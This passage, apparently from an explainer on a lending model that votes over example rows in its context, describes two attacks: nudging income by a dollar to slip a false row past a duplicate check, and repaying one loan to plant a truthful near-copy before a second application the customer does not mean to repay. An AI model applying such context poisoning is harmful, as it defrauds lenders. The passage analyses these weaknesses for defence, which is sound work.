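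An attacker could change the income by a dollar to avoid the check. In the five-row vote, a false row at a distance of 0.1 still raises the repaid share to 50.3%. Alparslan did not test near copies on the real models. A check for similar rows would catch more near copies but would also flag many genuine customers with similar finances.

A customer might be able to mislead the model with a truthfully labelled row. Someone could take out a loan, repay it, and apply again with nearly the same details but no intention of repaying. The context would then contain a near copy of the second application, labelled "repaid". The lender could leave applicants' own past loans out of the context, but for honest customers these are probably among the most useful rows it has.
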